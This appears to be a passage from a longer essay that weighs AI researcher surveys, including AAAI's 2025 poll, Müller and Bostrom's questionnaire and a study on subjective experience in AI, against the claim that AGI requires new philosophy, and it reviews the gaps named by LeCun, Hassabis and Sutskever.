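In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional society, 76% of the researchers who responded thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). Most of them may have thought AGI needed something quite different from new philosophy.

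### What the 76% were asked

The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. People who train the largest models were therefore probably a small minority, although they have their own reasons to be optimistic. According to Fortune (2025), predictions of imminent AGI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% figure may be based on far fewer than 475 people.

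The phrase "current AI approaches" is ambiguous. Fortune reported the result alongside a remark by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that scaling up language models would not be enough for human-level AI. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes the question as whether neural networks alone will be enough. These claims differ, because a researcher who expects AGI to come from a new kind of neural network would agree with LeCun and call scaling current approaches unlikely to work, but still think neural networks alone will be enough.

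Answers also depend on what people mean by AGI. Someone who defines AGI as a machine that chooses its own problems will expect less from scaling than someone who defines it as one that can do most paid work. A researcher who gives scaling a 30% chance and one who gives it no chance can both answer "unlikely."

The result is also getting old. Members of the panel behind the report discussed the subject again in December 2025, but AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presents a video of that discussion, not a new poll. The 76% figure dates from a year before the first systems attempted ARC-AGI-3, and we can't tell from it how many respondents have since changed their minds.

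AAAI's questions on reasoning show more clearly what respondents thought was missing. They estimated what share of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they follow explicit rules, as McCarthy's and Lenat's programs did. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half. That is about 160 people, or a third of the whole sample, if everyone who took the reasoning questions answered this one. It is hard to know what they were estimating. For example, when a language model writes a mathematical proof and a conventional program checks it, nobody can say what percentage of the result is symbolic. Still, people who want more symbolic AI are asking for a different architecture, and much of what they want already exists.

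In AAAI's survey, 80% of the respondents who took the questions on embodied AI agreed that it is helpful to learn about embodiment from psychology, neuroscience or philosophy. However, the question grouped philosophy with two sciences and was about what helps, not what AGI requires.

### An older question about unknown methods

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. The recipients included participants at two sets of conferences, members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most cited authors in AI. Müller and Bostrom avoided the term AGI and defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They asked which research approaches might contribute the most to it. Respondents could tick as many as they liked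 from a list of 17 answers, which included these.

| Answer | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine many mental abilities in one system | 42.0% |
| Algorithms that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| Other methods currently completely unknown | 32.5% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
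| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire did not list philosophy as an option. A follower of Deutsch would presumably have ticked "completely unknown", but so would anyone who expected an algorithm that nobody had yet invented. Google researchers published one such invention, the transformer, in 2017, after the survey. It is the network architecture behind today's language models, and it lets each word in a text draw on information from every other word. The third of respondents who expected something unknown were right at least that something new was still to be invented.

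Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, the other ingredients of today's systems, each got fewer votes than cognitive science. Most respondents didn't foresee which approaches would matter over the following decade, which is a reason to be careful with any poll about what is missing now.

Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. About 30 people ticked "no method will ever contribute", but only seven said the chance of high-level machine intelligence would never reach 50%. The rest must have skipped the second question, misunderstood the first, or held inconsistent views. Müller and Bostrom attached little importance to the options, which they included partly to get respondents thinking before forecasting a date.

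### What the named gaps are

LeCun has been the most consistent critic of relying on language models, and in September 2026 he still thought they were not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He wants machines to learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next, including the results of their own actions. A program can't predict how every leaf on a tree will move in the wind, so LeCun proposes an architecture and training method for predicting a summary of the next scene, without the details that nobody could foresee.

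Demis Hassabis, who proposed testing an AI on the knowledge of 1911, said in interviews in 2025 that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs as important as the transformer. He wanted systems that keep learning after training, remember more and plan further ahead. The Decoder's account of AAAI's report lists similar gaps in long-term planning, continual learning and understanding of the real world.

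Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that language models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, but later becomes a less capable programmer than a talented friend who practised for 100 hours. He thought some principle of machine learning would explain the difference. He said he had ideas about it but could not discuss them freely because companies now keep such ideas secret.

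In the same conversation, Sutskever described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear. In machine learning, a value function estimates how well things are going before the final result is in, as when a chess player who has just lost a piece knows the game is going badly. Sutskever suggested that emotions do something similar for people. If so, what the man lost had a causal role, and engineers could try to build something that plays it, whatever it feels like to have an emotion. On this reading, the case doesn't clearly support the capability premise, even though the man seems to have lost an ability because he lost a feeling.

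*From AGI to ASI* (2026), which considers how AI might progress from human-level to superhuman ability, describes a possible gap closer to philosophers' concerns. Systems trained on human concepts might reach an "abstraction barrier", where they can't form new concepts from raw data. This would be a limit on a system's categories, and Deutsch and Zahavy would both expect something like it. The paper lists the barrier as one of several things that might slow progress, and considers a shift to new algorithms if scaling stops producing gains. It also recommends working towards an understanding of advanced AI that doesn't depend on any particular method, which would be a scientific theory.

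| What is missing | Who thinks so | Kind of advance |
|---|---|---|
| More symbolic techniques | Most respondents to one AAAI question | Architecture |
| A learned world model | LeCun | Architecture |
| Learning after training, memory, long plans | Hassabis | Algorithm or architecture |
| Generalising as well as people do | Sutskever | Algorithm, perhaps a theory of learning |
| Forming new concepts from raw data | *From AGI to ASI*, as a possibility | Algorithm |
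| A theory of how minds create explanations | Deutsch | Philosophical advance |

These gaps can overlap. A theory of why people generalise so well might change what philosophers take knowledge to be, and Deutsch could then say that he and Sutskever were looking for the same thing under different names. But Sutskever expects to find such a theory by experimenting with neural networks, whereas Deutsch thinks philosophers have to work it out before programmers can begin.

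### From "scaling is not enough" to "philosophy is needed"

Someone who cites the 76% in support of new philosophy is reasoning roughly as follows.

1. Scaling current approaches will not produce AGI.
2. So AGI requires something besides scale.
3. So AGI requires new philosophy.

Step 2 follows from step 1 if AGI is possible, but step 3 does not follow from step 2. The missing thing might be an algorithm, an architecture, a different kind of data or a scientific theory.

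The survey still bears slightly on the claim that AGI requires new philosophy. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that scaling is enough, a 30% chance that AGI needs new engineering or science but no new philosophy, and a 10% chance that it needs new philosophy. If she then becomes certain that scaling will fail, the last two chances rise to 75% and 25%. New philosophy is now more likely, but still only a third as likely as new engineering or science alone. To change that ratio, she would need evidence that engineering and science can't fill the gap, and AAAI's respondents gave no opinion on that.

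*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, splits the first step into two questions: whether more computation and data will keep improving AI systems, and whether those improvements will produce general intelligence. It finds that the improvements have been remarkably consistent so far, which is good evidence on the first question. Deutsch could accept all of that evidence and still doubt that the improvements will produce general intelligence.

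Even if AGI needs a new approach, the wait may be short. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AI companies already have proposals for new methods but don't risk pursuing them while scaling still works. It predicts that if scaling stopped working, the companies would try these proposals and progress would resume after a few months of confusion. A few months seems optimistic, since backpropagation was widely known by 1986 but neural networks didn't transform image recognition until 2012. However, slow computers and small datasets caused much of that delay, and the companies now have fast computers and large datasets.

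### Whether researchers think machines need experience

AI researchers could also support the requirement claim by accepting the capability premise. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked about something close to that premise in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and a representative sample of 825 American adults. They used "subjective experience" to mean phenomenal experience, such as seeing, hearing or being in pain.

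They asked whether an AI could perform tasks as well as a person without having subjective experience. Most of the public thought that it would need experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on the list for which a majority of the AI researchers thought so. These researchers are not experts on consciousness, so their opinion is weak evidence that the capability premise is false, but it shows that most of them would not accept the premise as a reason to stop and wait for a theory of experience.

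Respondents considered conscious machines possible. Their median estimate of the chance that some AI system had subjective experience was 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. The mean for 2024 was about 12% because a minority gave large figures. Respondents also gave a median chance of 60% that we would be able to tell if an AI system had subjective experience.

Philosophers are divided too. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran among professional philosophers, about 3% accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems at the time were conscious, and about 39% towards the view that some future systems will be. Neither survey can show whether a machine could be conscious.

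### Who answers, and how well they forecast

Dreyfus refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, adding that the exercise was a waste of time. If others who thought AI was on the wrong track felt the same way, the poll left out many of the people most likely to say that something fundamental was missing. Müller and Bostrom tried to check by pressing 28 people who had not replied, but only three responded, too few to show whether this had happened.

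Dreksler and colleagues reduced this problem by not mentioning consciousness in their invitations and paying respondents the equivalent of $50. Even so, only 6.2% of the researchers who received an invitation took part.

A survey's results also depend on which experts it reaches. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, 46% of respondents from the AGI conferences selected whole brain emulation as a promising approach, while none of the most cited authors did.

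Experts have been wrong about progress in both directions. Some of the 67 British and American computer scientists polled in the early 1970s expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years. At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those who voted said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, reported that benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

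That record is a reason to discount the 76% somewhat, since people who underestimate how fast current methods are improving may also underestimate how far those methods will go. But benchmarks only show progress on the abilities they test. If AI systems lack an ability that no benchmark measures, such as choosing their own research problems, experts could mispredict every score and still be right that scaling will not supply that ability.
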